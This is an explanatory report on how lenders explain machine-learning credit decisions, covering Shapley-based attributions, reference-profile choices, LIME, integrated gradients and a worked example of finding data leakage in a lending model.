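# Explaining Automated Credit Decisions: Debugging Lending Models and Informing Refused Applicants

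## How automated lenders decide, and who needs an explanation

In an automated credit decision, a lender relies wholly or partly on the output of a statistical model to grant, refuse or price a loan. Lenders have used such models for decades for credit cards, car loans, mortgages and other consumer credit. Explaining such a decision means saying what about the applicant led to it. Lenders produce explanations mainly for their own staff, who study them to find faults in the model, and for refused applicants, who receive a short version, as US law requires.

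Debugging a simple lending model and explaining its decisions to refused applicants are both fairly easy. But many lenders are now moving to models that combine hundreds of pieces of information about each applicant, and nobody can read the reasons for a refusal directly from such a model.

### From application to decision

When someone applies for a credit card, the lender gets facts such as income and housing costs from the application form. It also orders a file from a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's borrowing. Software turns this material into features, the inputs to the model. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the US non-profit research centre FinRegLab drew up with a working group of banks, lists the information usually used: whether the person has paid on time, how much of their available credit is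 already in use, how long their accounts have been open, what kinds of credit they have handled, and how many new accounts they have. Each kind of information can yield many features. For example, late payments in the past six months, in the past two years and on credit cards alone are three separate inputs.

The model converts the features into a predicted probability that the applicant will default within a set period. Developers fit it to past loans with known outcomes. Those records mostly describe people the lender approved, so the model has the least evidence about the kinds of applicants the lender used to reject. Many lenders then rescale the probability into a score. FICO and VantageScore, two of the most widely used general US credit scores, run from 300 to 850, and a higher score means lower risk.

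A lender turns a prediction into a decision by setting a cutoff, the score below which it refuses applicants. In an example from FinRegLab, a lender approves everyone at 700 or above, refuses everyone below 600, and looks more closely at those in between. The score can also determine the terms of the loan. A mortgage applicant with a score of 760 might pay 6% interest, while one with 660 might pay 6.7%.

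Lenders decide some applications without relying on the score. For example, a lender may have a fixed rule to refuse anyone who has gone bankrupt in the past two years, however good the rest of their file looks. Lenders with simpler models tend to add more such rules to cover risks that the model misses, and a human underwriter may make the final decision. Most explanation methods explain the score, so they would not give the reason for a refusal that came from a bankruptcy rule.

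### Scorecards and machine-learning models

The traditional model is logistic regression. If *p* is the probability of default and *x*₁ to *x*ₖ are the features, the model is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

Each weight *b* is the same for every applicant. Because the formula is a plain sum, a lender can divide each feature into bands, give each band a number of points, and print the points in a table called a scorecard. Here is an invented scorecard with a cutoff of 120 points, filled in for one applicant.

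| Feature | Applicant's value | Points earned | Most points available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limit in use | 85% | 15 | 60 |
| Late payments in the past year | 1 | 20 | 55 |
| Age of oldest account | 3 years | 25 | 45 |
| Credit applications in the past six months | 2 | 30 | 40 |
| **Total** | | **90** | **200** |

The applicant falls 30 points short. If 20 points double the odds of repayment, and a score of 120 means a 5% chance of default, then a score of 90 means a chance of about 13%. Anyone with the table can see that heavy use of the credit limit lost the applicant the most points, 45. They can also see that an applicant who paid the cards down far enough to earn the full 60 points would score 135 and get the card.

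Keeping the model this clear makes it less accurate. Plain logistic regression gives a feature the same effect for everybody. Developers also try to avoid using closely correlated features together, since the model cannot reliably separate their effects, and credit data contain many such features. FinRegLab gives the example of a dataset with four versions of "largest limit on a card or credit line". A developer might keep two of them without really knowing what risk each one captures, and developers seldom record why they dropped the others. Even a scorecard is therefore only partly transparent, because it shows how many points a feature is worth but much less about why the feature was included.

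Gradient-boosted tree models add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no splits, such as "more than 80% of the limit in use" and then "late payment in the past six months", and assigns a number to each final group. Each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. XGBoost, a common version, can generate thousands of trees. A neural network instead passes the features through one or more layers of intermediate values, each of which combines several inputs.

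Both kinds of model can capture patterns that a plain scorecard misses. For example, FinRegLab mentions that a recent late payment on a card the customer hardly ever uses may be a much weaker sign of default than the same lapse on a card in constant use. People who use an average share of their credit limit may also be safer than both those who almost never borrow and those close to the maximum.

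A model that contains patterns like these can't be reduced to a points table, because the effect of a late payment depends on the rest of the applicant's file. Correlated features make the model even harder to explain. When it includes dozens of slightly different measures of lateness, the effect of paying late is spread across them and no single one looks important. Some models have dozens or hundreds of inputs and others have thousands, and banks generally use fewer than other lenders. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, found models with more than a thousand input variables at some of the car-loan companies it examined (*Supervisory Highlights*, 2025).

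Lenders accept this complexity because they expect better predictions. A lender that ranks applicants more accurately can approve more people who will repay, make fewer loans that go bad, and set prices closer to the real risk. The gain could matter most for people with short or patchy credit records, whom traditional models assess badly. In 2020, about an eighth of US adults had too little conventional data for the most common scores to rate them at all. The software also searches automatically through combinations of features that developers would otherwise have to try by hand, and the lender may need fewer policy rules alongside the model. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, wrote for the banking supervisors of the European Central Bank (ECB) that banks report better risk assessment and lower default rates but still find it hard to quantify the financial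 benefit.

### How widely lenders use machine learning

Published estimates of how many banks use AI range from about one in seven to more than nine in ten, mainly because they count different things. The highest, 92% of EU banks, comes from *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025), published by the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator. That figure covers AI used for any purpose, from customer service to fraud detection. The EBA also defines AI broadly. Its *Special topic* on AI, which draws on a 2024 survey, counts regression analysis as an AI method, so a bank with a traditional scorecard could qualify.

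The best evidence on credit scoring itself comes from workshops the ECB ran in 2025 with 13 of the large banks it supervises. Ten of them used AI for credit scoring. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), these ten made up about 67% of the large supervised banks that reported such systems in live use, which implies a total of about 15. The supervisors' 2024 data covered 110 institutions, so about 14% reported using AI for credit scoring.

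Surveys that reach beyond large banks give higher numbers. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 54% of industry respondents were piloting or using AI in credit risk and underwriting. The figure covers every type of AI, and the respondents included many young financial-technology firms, some of which may not lend. In a survey by the consultancy Forrester, about two-thirds of nearly 1,200 decision-makers reported live use of machine learning, according to Fintech News. That number deserves less weight because the sample included telecoms companies and the survey was commissioned by Experian, a credit bureau with a commercial interest in the subject. The evidence for the United States is less precise. FinRegLab's *The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2021) estimated that machine-learning models were already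 effectively deciding tens of thousands of consumer and small-business applications a week, and the centre's 2026 framework describes banks as increasingly motivated to adopt them.

The workshops also showed how 13 banks use these systems, though Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from them. The banks mainly used tree-based models for credit scoring, and none used generative AI for it. Most ran the new model alongside older tools, at least at first. Staff usually made the final decision with the model's help, but the banks often automated decisions on small retail loans. At some banks, however, the ECB found that "human in the loop" meant only that an employee would explain the decision to a customer who asked.

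None of the 13 banks let a model keep learning after deployment. This helps anyone who has to explain a refusal, because the model stays fixed between updates and an analyst can rerun the same application through it.

### What counts as an explanation

The banks in the workshops did not agree on what explainability means. Most told the ECB that they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions. Others could name the risk factors behind an output but could not trace the process that led to it. *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), defines explainability as the extent to which a human can be given an account of a model's output. The definition does not specify what the account should cover or where it comes from.

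A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all applicants, for instance that late payments are its most influential group of features. A local explanation describes what drove the output for one applicant. Late payments may matter most overall but have nothing to do with the refusal of someone who has always paid on time, so refusal reasons have to come from local explanations.

An interpretable model is simple enough that its structure shows how each feature affects the score, as the scorecard above does. Newer designs are meant to keep that property while fitting the data more closely. For example, *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) built two such models with only ten features on data from the online lender Lending Club, and reported performance comparable to XGBoost. A post hoc explanation comes from running a separate method on the trained model.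 The most common methods give each feature a number for its contribution to the score. The two approaches overlap in practice. FinRegLab reports that most lenders restrict the complexity of their models to some degree and also use post hoc tools, and that even a model its makers call inherently interpretable can involve mathematics that needs careful testing.

Post hoc explanations may be wrong about the model, a problem that scorecards barely have. Faithfulness, which FinRegLab's framework calls fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. Some lenders used to fit a second, simpler model to the outputs of the first and explain that one instead. The reasons looked familiar and sensible, but they described the wrong model, and FinRegLab advises against using them in notices to applicants. Faithfulness is also hard to verify because there is no known set of true reasons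 for a complex model's output to compare an explanation against. Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative* lists this difficulty among the limits of current techniques. One partial check is to change the features that the explanation names and see whether the score moves as much as the explanation implies.

### Three audiences

Developers, and the independent validators who check their work, want to know whether the model is wrong. Banks expect validators to ask whether a model relies on relationships that make sense and whether it will still work when conditions change. A validator wants to see the exact feature, with its technical name and the size of its effect, and will look at thousands of cases to find the odd ones. An explanation that reveals an absurd reason for a refusal is useful to developers and validators because it can expose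 a fault in the model.

Applicants have only their own case to go on and usually have no access to the model. They want to know why the lender refused them, whether the information behind the refusal is correct, and what they could change before trying again. An accurate list of how each of 300 inputs contributed to the decision would be nearly useless to them. US guidance discourages giving more than four or five reasons, to avoid overwhelming people.

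Supervisors need to establish whether the lender obeys the law, including the rules on discrimination and on giving reasons. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 56% of regulators named opacity among the top risks of AI in finance. Supervisors have to examine the process that produces explanations, not just individual explanations. When CFPB examiners reviewed the car lenders with the very large models, they found that the companies had never validated whether their method of choosing reasons gave accurate results. Any single notice might have been correct, but the lenders had no good way of knowing. The examiners told them to test the method.

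An explanation that suits one of these readers can easily fail another. FinRegLab discusses a reason worded as "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans". An applicant who has never missed a mortgage payment will see at once that this is a mistake. One who has missed several may decide to pay the mortgage first and fall behind on credit cards, although serious delinquency on the cards would probably hurt the score just as much. Some lenders therefore prefer a broader phrase, such as "recent delinquencies on credit accounts". That is better advice for many applicants, but it makes a mistake in the mortgage record harder to notice, and it is little help to a validator who suspects that the mortgage feature is faulty.

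## How a local explanation divides a score among features

On a plain scorecard, each feature contributes its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and some comparison value, and the contributions add up to the difference in scores. Gradient-boosted trees and neural networks have no fixed weight for each feature. Part of the score can come from a combination of features, and it isn't obvious how to divide that part among them.

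An invented model with two features is small enough to work through by hand. The features are utilization (the percentage of the credit limit in use) and the number of late payments in the past year.

Risk points = 0.04 × utilization + 0.8 × late payments, plus 1 if utilization exceeds 80 and late payments are at least 2

The lender refuses applications that score above 3.0 points. One applicant has a utilization of 90% and three late payments. The score is 7.0 points, with 3.6 for utilization, 2.4 for late payments, and 1 for having both problems at once. A typical approved profile, with a utilization of 30% and an average of 0.5 late payments, scores 1.6. Of the 5.4-point difference, 2.4 points come from utilization alone, 2.0 from late payments alone, and 1 from the combination.

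### Switching features one at a time

The best-known way to split that point comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to share the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. To apply the idea to a lending model, analysts replace the people with features. They start from the reference profile, switch its features to the applicant's values one at a time, and record how much the score changes at each step. If there are two features, they can be switched in two different orders.

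| Order of switching | Score at each step | Change from utilization | Change from late payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization first | 1.6 → 4.0 → 7.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Late payments first | 1.6 → 3.6 → 7.0 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| **Average** | | **2.9** | **2.5** |

Whichever feature is switched second completes the risky combination and is credited with the extra point, so averaging over both orders gives each feature half of it. The Shapley values are therefore 2.9 for utilization and 2.5 for late payments, which makes utilization the leading reason for the high score.

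With more features there are more orders to average over. The general formula for feature *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ ( |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ) × ( *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) )

Here *n* is the number of features, *S* is a set of features that have switched before feature *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The sum runs over every set that leaves out *i*, including the empty one. *v*(*S*) is the model's score for a mixed profile, with the applicant's values for the features in *S* and the reference values for the rest. The second bracket is therefore the change in the score when *i* switches.

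The first bracket is a weight equal to the share of the *n*! possible orders in which the features in *S*, and no others, come before *i*. With two features, both weights are 1/2. With three, the weight is 1/3 when *i* comes first, 1/3 when it comes last, and 1/6 for each of the two features that could precede it when it comes second.

The contributions always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score. In any single order, the steps start at the reference score and end at the applicant's, so the changes sum to that difference. In the table, 2.4 + 3.0 and 3.4 + 2.0 both equal 5.4. Averaging each feature's changes over the orders gives contributions with the same total.

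Shapley proved that only this division meets four conditions. The contributions add up to the total, a feature that never changes the result gets nothing, and features with interchangeable roles get equal amounts. Finally, if a model is the sum of two smaller models, each feature's contribution is the sum of its contributions to the two.

The proof that supporters of Shapley-based explanations often cite applies only after someone has defined *v*, which means deciding what score to use when only some of the applicant's values are in place. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares several definitions from earlier research and shows that they can give very different contributions for the same prediction. It uses the name baseline Shapley for the version above, which fills in missing values from one complete profile.

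Splitting the extra point equally between the two features is also a convention. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to report combined effects separately. For the invented applicant, it would give 2.4 points for utilization alone, 2.0 for late payments alone and 1.0 for the pair. A validator may prefer this version because a strange combined effect is easy to miss when it is split between two ordinary-looking contributions.

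### Comparing with a single reference profile

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) adapted baseline Shapley to credit refusals at the US bank Wells Fargo. The analyst supplies the model, the refused applicant and one profile that the model would approve, and gets back one number per feature. The team tested the method on a neural network that refused anyone with a predicted default probability above 25%, using 50,000 simulated credit-card customers with ten features each. For the approved profile, they set each feature at its 75th percentile, which gave a default probability of 1.6%.

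One refused applicant had a predicted probability of 29.4%. A short credit history accounted for about 60% of the gap between the applicant and the reference, and credit inquiries in the past year for another 31%. The explanation divided this gap in log odds, the left-hand side of the logistic regression formula, rather than in probabilities. On that scale, the applicant was 3.24 units from the reference but only about 0.22 units past the cutoff. Most of the gap was therefore between a very safe customer and one the bank would only just have accepted.

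The choice of comparison profile can change which reason ranks highest. Suppose the lender compares the invented applicant with a barely approved profile that has a utilization of 60%, 0.5 late payments and a score of 2.8 points. Switching utilization now adds 1.2 points if it is switched first and 2.2 if it is switched second, an average of 1.7. Late payments still average 2.5, so they are now the leading reason. The two averages add up to 4.2 points, the full difference between the two scores.

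| Reference profile | Reference score | Utilization | Late payments | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical approved (30%, 0.5) | 1.6 | **2.9** | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| Barely approved (60%, 0.5) | 2.8 | 1.7 | **2.5** | 4.2 |

The applicant and the model are the same in both rows, but utilization contributes less in the second because the barely approved person also uses much of their credit limit. Both results are correct. The first explains why the applicant looks riskier than a typical customer, and the second why they look riskier than someone who was barely approved. Lenders have to choose a comparison before they can turn contributions into the reasons on a notice.

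Some choices of reference can hide a feature's influence. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest giving the reference profile the applicant's values for features they can't change, such as age. Those features then get a contribution of zero, so the explanation covers only things the applicant could act on. But the model may still use them, so a validator looking for improper features should not rely on this kind of explanation.

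### Averaging over a reference group

The choice of a single reference profile is somewhat arbitrary, and an average profile may not resemble any real person because it can include impossible values, such as half a late payment. Analysts therefore often calculate the contributions against each member of a group of applicants and average the results. The averaged contributions add up to the applicant's score minus the group's average score.

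Comparing the applicant once with the group's average profile can give a different split. Suppose the group is two approved people, one with a utilization of 20% and two late payments, the other with 40% and none. The average contributions for the invented applicant are 3.15 for utilization and 1.85 for late payments. Against the average profile of 30% and one late payment, they are 2.9 and 2.1. The results differ because the first person already has two late payments. In the comparison with that person, only utilization can trigger the extra point, so it gets the whole point, and averaging the profiles first loses this detail.

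Calculating Shapley values directly soon becomes impossible as the number of features grows. For each reference, the model must score every mix of applicant and reference values, which means 2ⁿ scores for *n* features. Twenty features need about a million scores, which Nair and colleagues consider manageable, but a hundred would need more than 10³⁰. General-purpose methods therefore score only a sample of the mixes, which introduces random error into their results.

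SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) has a much faster method for tree models, called TreeSHAP. Interventional TreeSHAP is the version that uses a reference group, and its contributions are exact for that group. It is called interventional because it replaces one feature's value at a time without adjusting the others. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) proves that the method works and sets out the steps.

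The algorithm first breaks the model into pieces. A gradient-boosted score is a sum over trees, and each tree is a sum over its leaves, the final groups into which it sorts applicants. A leaf adds its value to the score only if a profile meets the condition at every split on the path to that leaf. A feature's contribution to a sum equals the sum of its contributions to each term, so the algorithm can handle one tree, one leaf and one reference at a time.

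For each leaf, the algorithm checks which splits on the way there the applicant passes and which the reference passes. If both fail the same split, no mix of the two can reach the leaf, and the leaf contributes nothing. If both pass, the split makes no difference. What remains are splits that only one of them passes. A mixed profile reaches the leaf only if it takes the applicant's value wherever only the applicant passes and the reference value wherever only the reference passes. (If the same feature would have to take both values, the leaf is out of reach again.)

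So there is only one relevant mix to consider, and the long Shapley sum shrinks to a single term. Suppose the leaf has the value *u*, only the applicant passes on *a* features, and only the reference passes on *b* features. Then

- each of the *a* features receives *u* × (*a* − 1)! *b*! / (*a* + *b*)!
- each of the *b* features loses *u* × *a*! (*b* − 1)! / (*a* + *b*)!

The extra point in the invented model works like a leaf with the value 1 behind two splits, "utilization above 80" and "at least 2 late payments". The applicant passes both splits and the typical approved profile passes neither, so *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, and each feature receives 1 × 1! × 0! / 2! = 0.5. This gives the same half point as before without listing any orders. The algorithm then sums the results over all leaves and trees and averages over the references.

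The saving is large in practice. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that general-purpose sampling methods would need almost two days of processor time to give stable results for one medical dataset with 333 features.

Exact calculation still requires choosing a reference group, and software can easily make that choice without the user noticing. In the SHAP library's documentation, the developers suggest a reference group of 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen records. If the user supplies a group, the library currently defaults to the interventional method. Otherwise, it uses a different method based on the number of training examples that went down each branch of the trees. Two analysts can therefore get different contributions for the same refusal, even if they use the same model and library and leave the method on its default setting.

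The library also works in log odds by default for XGBoost classifiers. Analysts can convert the total into a probability, but they can't convert the contributions individually, because the same change in log odds moves a 40% risk by many more percentage points than a 2% risk. An optional check tests whether the contributions and the average score add up to the model's output. It catches programming errors but doesn't show whether the reference group was sensible.

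### How correlated features share credit

The most direct problem correlated features cause for attributions is that one behaviour, such as paying late, can be spread over several inputs. Suppose the invented model has two identical late-payment features, each with a weight of 0.4, instead of one with a weight of 0.8, and only the first can trigger the extra point. Against the barely approved profile, the two features now contribute 1.5 and 1.0 points. Utilization still contributes 1.7, so it replaces late payment as the leading reason, even though everyone's score is unchanged and late payments still contribute 2.5 points in total.

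The analyst can solve this problem by treating overlapping features as one and switching them together. Nair and colleagues did this for a second refused applicant, whose predicted default probability was 85.8%. Taken separately, three measures of late payment accounted for 31%, 17% and 29% of the gap, close to the 26% for credit history. As a group they accounted for 76%, against 30% for credit history. (These add up to more than 100% because balances made a negative contribution.) The grouped result is easier to explain, but it depends on someone's judgement about which features belong together. The analyst also has to recalculate it, because it isn't always the sum of the separate contributions.

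Grouping also avoids some impossible profiles. If a method changes a card balance but leaves the limit and utilization unchanged, the three figures are inconsistent. Even a possible profile may be so rare that the model had almost no training data like it, and its score for that profile may be meaningless. Interventional values depend partly on such scores.

Conditional Shapley values are meant to avoid this. Instead of reference values, they use the average score among people who share the applicant's values on the features already switched. For example, with utilization set to 90%, the calculation would average over the late payments of people with nearly full cards. These people probably pay late more often than others, so the calculation would attribute some of the effect of late payments to utilization.

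*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this sharing with a model that adds up three features with weights of 1, 2 and 3. Each feature averages zero, and the person being scored has a value of 1 on each. If the features are unrelated, their contributions are 1, 2 and 3. If the last two have a correlation of ρ, their conditional contributions become 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. At a correlation of 0.8 these are 2.4 and 2.6, and as the correlation approaches 1 both approach 2.5. Their interventional values stay at 2 and 3 whatever the correlation.

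A conditional value can be nonzero for a feature that the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues showed this with a model that predicted deaths among 25,535 people in a US health survey. They left body mass index out of the model, but its conditional value was still nonzero because the index was correlated with features that the model did use. Such a value might help an analyst look for proxies, but it would be misleading as a reason for refusing a loan.

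They also compared the two approaches on loans from Lending Club. For each applicant, they ranked the features by contribution and reset up to ten of them, in that order, to their average values. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. The test was almost bound to favour that ranking, because in a linear model like theirs, an interventional contribution is the feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is the change that resetting it produces. Still, the result shows that interventional values measure how the model responds to each input. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) also favours interventional values for loan applicants who want to know which features directly affect their chances.

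Conditional values are also harder to calculate. According to *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), they have become standard in the research literature, but software usually has to approximate how the features vary together. Rough approximations can fail badly. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if nobody else in the training data has exactly the applicant's value on any feature, a naive calculation gives every feature the same contribution, whatever the model does. The interventional version with sensible groups is therefore the better choice for explaining what a lending model did, as long as analysts check that the mixed profiles are plausible.

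### LIME and integrated gradients

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, doesn't start from a reference at all. It takes the model and the applicant and generates many artificial applicants by varying the features. The model scores them all, and LIME then fits a simple linear formula *g* to those scores. It chooses the weights in *g* to minimise

Σ *w*(*z*) × ( *f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*) )²

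where *z* is an artificial applicant, *f*(*z*) is the model's score, and *w*(*z*) is a weight that shrinks as *z* gets further from the real applicant. Users usually limit *g* to a few features to keep it readable. The output is a list of slopes, each of which describes how the score changes with one feature near this applicant.

The answer depends on what counts as near. Suppose every artificial applicant is close enough to the invented one to have a utilization above 80% and at least two late payments. LIME then finds the correct slopes, 0.04 and 0.8, but everyone in the sample gets the extra point, so it becomes part of the constant term. An analyst who uses the slopes to explain the gap to the typical approved profile can account for only 4.4 of the 5.4 points. A wider neighbourhood would include some applicants without the extra point, and LIME would mix the point into the slopes. Nair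 and colleagues reject LIME for refusals because a straight-line formula may not fit the region between the refused and approved profiles when they are far apart.

Integrated gradients is a method for neural networks and other models whose output changes smoothly. It needs a reference profile *r* as well as the applicant *x*. Instead of switching the features one by one, it moves all of them together in a straight line from *r* to *x*. Along the way it tracks the gradient, which is how fast the score changes with each feature. The contribution of feature *i* is

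IG*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *rᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*r* + α(*x* − *r*))/∂*xᵢ* dα

where α goes from 0 at the reference to 1 at the applicant. In words, it is the distance the feature travels times its average gradient on the way. For a smooth model these contributions also add up to the gap in scores, because summing the rate of change along a path gives the total change. Tree models move in jumps and have no usable gradient, so lenders can't use the method for them.

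Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley can disagree even when they use the same reference. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that cubes the sum of two features, whose values are 5 and 1, with a reference of zero for both. Of the total of 216, integrated gradients assigns 180 to the first feature and 36 to the second, while baseline Shapley assigns 170 and 46.

In a lending model, a disagreement like this could change the leading reason. A neural network might copy the invented model but replace the jump with a steep, smooth rise. On the line from the barely approved profile to the applicant, late payments pass 2 slightly before utilization passes 80. The rise therefore happens as utilization crosses its threshold, and utilization gets nearly all of the extra point. Utilization then contributes about 2.2 and late payments about 2.0, whereas baseline Shapley gave them 1.7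 and 2.5.

### How often the reference group changes the leading reason

In October 2026, Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much the reference group matters in simulated credit data (*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, 2026). They generated five sets of 300,000 records that resemble credit bureau files and sorted the features into six blocks, including delinquency (late payments) and revolving credit (the limit, balance and utilization on cards and similar accounts). For each set, they trained an XGBoost model, set the cutoff to refuse the riskiest 20%, and explained 400 refusals with baseline Shapley values for the blocks.

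They compared each refused applicant with two sets of 50 people who had only just passed. They drew one set at random from a narrow band of scores on the approved side of the cutoff. The other set contained the people in that band most similar to the refused applicant, measured by how often the model's trees put both in the same leaf. Switching from the random set to the similar set changed the leading block for 32% of the refused applicants. It changed from delinquency to revolving credit for 11%, and from revolving credit to delinquency for 5%.

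That effect is large compared with the effect of errors in the model itself. Because the data were simulated, Sudjianto and Burakov knew the true formula behind the defaults and could explain it instead of the trained model. With the references held fixed, this switch changed the leading block for only about 7% of applicants.

One applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of a $30,809 limit. The contributions are in log odds.

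| | Random references | Similar references |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilization of the references | 53% | 27% |
| References with a late account | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of delinquency | **1.87** | 0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit | −0.07 | **1.14** |
| Total gap, all six blocks | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random references used as much of their credit as the applicant did, so revolving credit explained none of the gap. The similar references had all paid late but used much less of their credit, so revolving credit became the main reason. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large. They also analysed 9,443 real home-equity credit records but didn't report how changing the reference group affected those explanations, so the 32% may not apply to a real lender's applicants.

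Their main proposal is a conditional version of the weight of evidence. The traditional version, which many scorecards use, compares how common a value is among people who default and people who repay, so it is the same for everyone with that value. The conditional version measures how much the odds of default change when the lender already knows the rest of an applicant's file and then learns one block of it. Suppose people with otherwise identical files default 10% of the time, and this applicant's card use raises the estimate to 20%. The odds rise by a factor of 2.25, and the conditional weight of evidence is the natural logarithm of 2.25, or 0.81.

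In the simulation, the most accurate way to estimate this was to average the full model's predictions over people whose files were similar outside the block. Its typical error ranged from 0.09 to 0.18 across blocks, compared with 0.15 to 0.21 for retraining the model without the block. The estimates were good enough for strong effects, such as that of delinquency, but not for instalment debt, where the error was about as large as the effect.

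Conditional weight of evidence needs no group of approved applicants for comparison, but it can't replace an attribution as the source of refusal reasons. If a file contains two identical measures of lateness, each has a conditional weight of zero because it adds nothing once the other is known. Conditional weight also describes the evidence a feature provides about default, which may differ from how the model used the feature. For the applicant in the table, the true values were 2.01 for delinquency and 1.05 for revolving credit, so both counted against that person. Sudjianto and Burakov still treat the choice between the two reference groups as a policy decision that the lender can't settle by calculation.

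## Using explanations to find spurious features and data errors

A lending model can fit past defaults well for reasons that have nothing to do with whether a new applicant will repay. It may have learned from a faulty column in the data, or from a pattern that has since ended. Local explanations can help developers find such faults by showing which features influenced a decision, so that developers can judge whether those features should have mattered. Developers can also recalculate an explanation with several reference groups, because they don't have to settle on one set of reasons for a notice to a refused applicant.

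Explanations work fairly well for confirming suspected faults, but there is much less evidence that they help people discover unsuspected ones.

### From odd decisions to a suspect feature

Suppose a lender trains a gradient-boosted model on 10,000 past personal loans, 1,000 of which ended in default. Most applicants are existing customers, and one feature is the number of phone calls between the lender and the customer in the past year. The model does extremely well on loans the developers held back for testing. But a few weeks after launch, branch staff complain that it is refusing long-standing customers with clean records.

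The developer starts by collecting decisions that look wrong. Approved loans that default are useful, but defaults take months to appear. The lender also never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Early on, the developer therefore has to rely on refusals that surprise experienced underwriters. In this case, the developer has 200 such refusals, all of customers with no late payments and low card balances.

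The next step is to calculate feature attributions for all 200 surprising refusals and look for a pattern. A single strange explanation proves little, because even a good model makes some strange predictions. Here, the number of calls contributes most to 150 of the 200 surprising refusals but to only 20 of 200 ordinary ones, so it is the most likely source of the problem.

When there are thousands of cases, software can sort the explanations into clusters. Researchers at the Bank of England did this in 2019 with a model of mortgage default. The current interest rate and the size of the loan relative to the property's value were key drivers of default, but the explanations varied a lot between groups of loans.

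Explanation tools divide importance among overlapping features, so developers should usually combine those features before looking for patterns. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) worked with FinRegLab to test open-source explanation tools and tools from seven technology companies on models trained on real US credit bureau data. They used each tool to identify the ten features that mattered most to a model overall. On complex models with more than 600 features, pairs of SHAP-based tools shared fewer than three of their ten features on average. The overlap rose to eight out of ten when the researchers grouped features by type of credit bureau information.

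### Plotting the suspect feature

An attribution doesn't show how the score would change at other values of the feature. Developers use two kinds of plot for that. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot takes one applicant, changes the suspect feature step by step while holding everything else fixed, and draws the model's output as a curve. A partial dependence plot is the average of those curves over many applicants. For feature *j* set to the value *v*, the partial dependence is

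PD*ⱼ*(*v*) = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*v*, *x*ᵢ without feature *j*)

where *N* is the number of applicants, *f* is the model, and *x*ᵢ is the file of applicant *i*.

The two-feature model from the previous section shows why both plots are useful. It adds an extra risk point when utilization is above 80% and there are at least two late payments. Here are the curves for two applicants as the number of late payments changes.

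| Late payments | Applicant with 90% utilization | Applicant with 30% utilization | Partial dependence (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 5.3 |

The average score rises by 1.3 points between one and two late payments, but one applicant's score rises by 1.8 and the other's by 0.8. Unlike the average, the individual curves show that the extra jump affects only people with nearly full cards.

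FinRegLab warns that both plots, like interventional Shapley values, can rely on combinations of features that no real applicant would have. The developer should check how many actual applicants lie near a strange bend in a curve before treating it as a fault.

In the lender's model, the partial dependence plot for phone calls is almost flat from zero to two calls and then rises sharply at three. Nearly all the individual curves do the same. Three calls therefore add a lot of predicted risk whatever else is in the file, which is hard to explain as ordinary customer behaviour.

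### Tracing and fixing the leak

The developer now needs a hypothesis to test against other data. One possibility is that the lender's own collectors made many of the calls. The developer compares the dates in the call log with the dates of the loans and finds that the data team counted each customer's calls a year after the loan began. By then, some borrowers had already defaulted and collectors had been phoning them.

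This is leakage, which means the training data contain information that the model won't have when it makes a real decision. A new applicant can't yet have received collection calls about the loan they are applying for. If they have called three times, they were probably asking about a statement or changing their address.

The developer recounts the calls as they stood on each application date.

| When the lender counted the calls | Defaulters with 3 or more calls | Repayers with 3 or more calls | Default rate with 3 or more calls | Default rate with fewer calls |
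|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year after the loan began | 900 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | 67% | 1.2% |
| On the application date | 60 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | 12% | 9.9% |

The AUC (area under the curve), a common measure of a model's accuracy, is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A model using only whether a customer had at least three calls would have an AUC of 0.925 with the faulty count and 0.505 with the correct one, so almost all of the feature's apparent value came from the leak.

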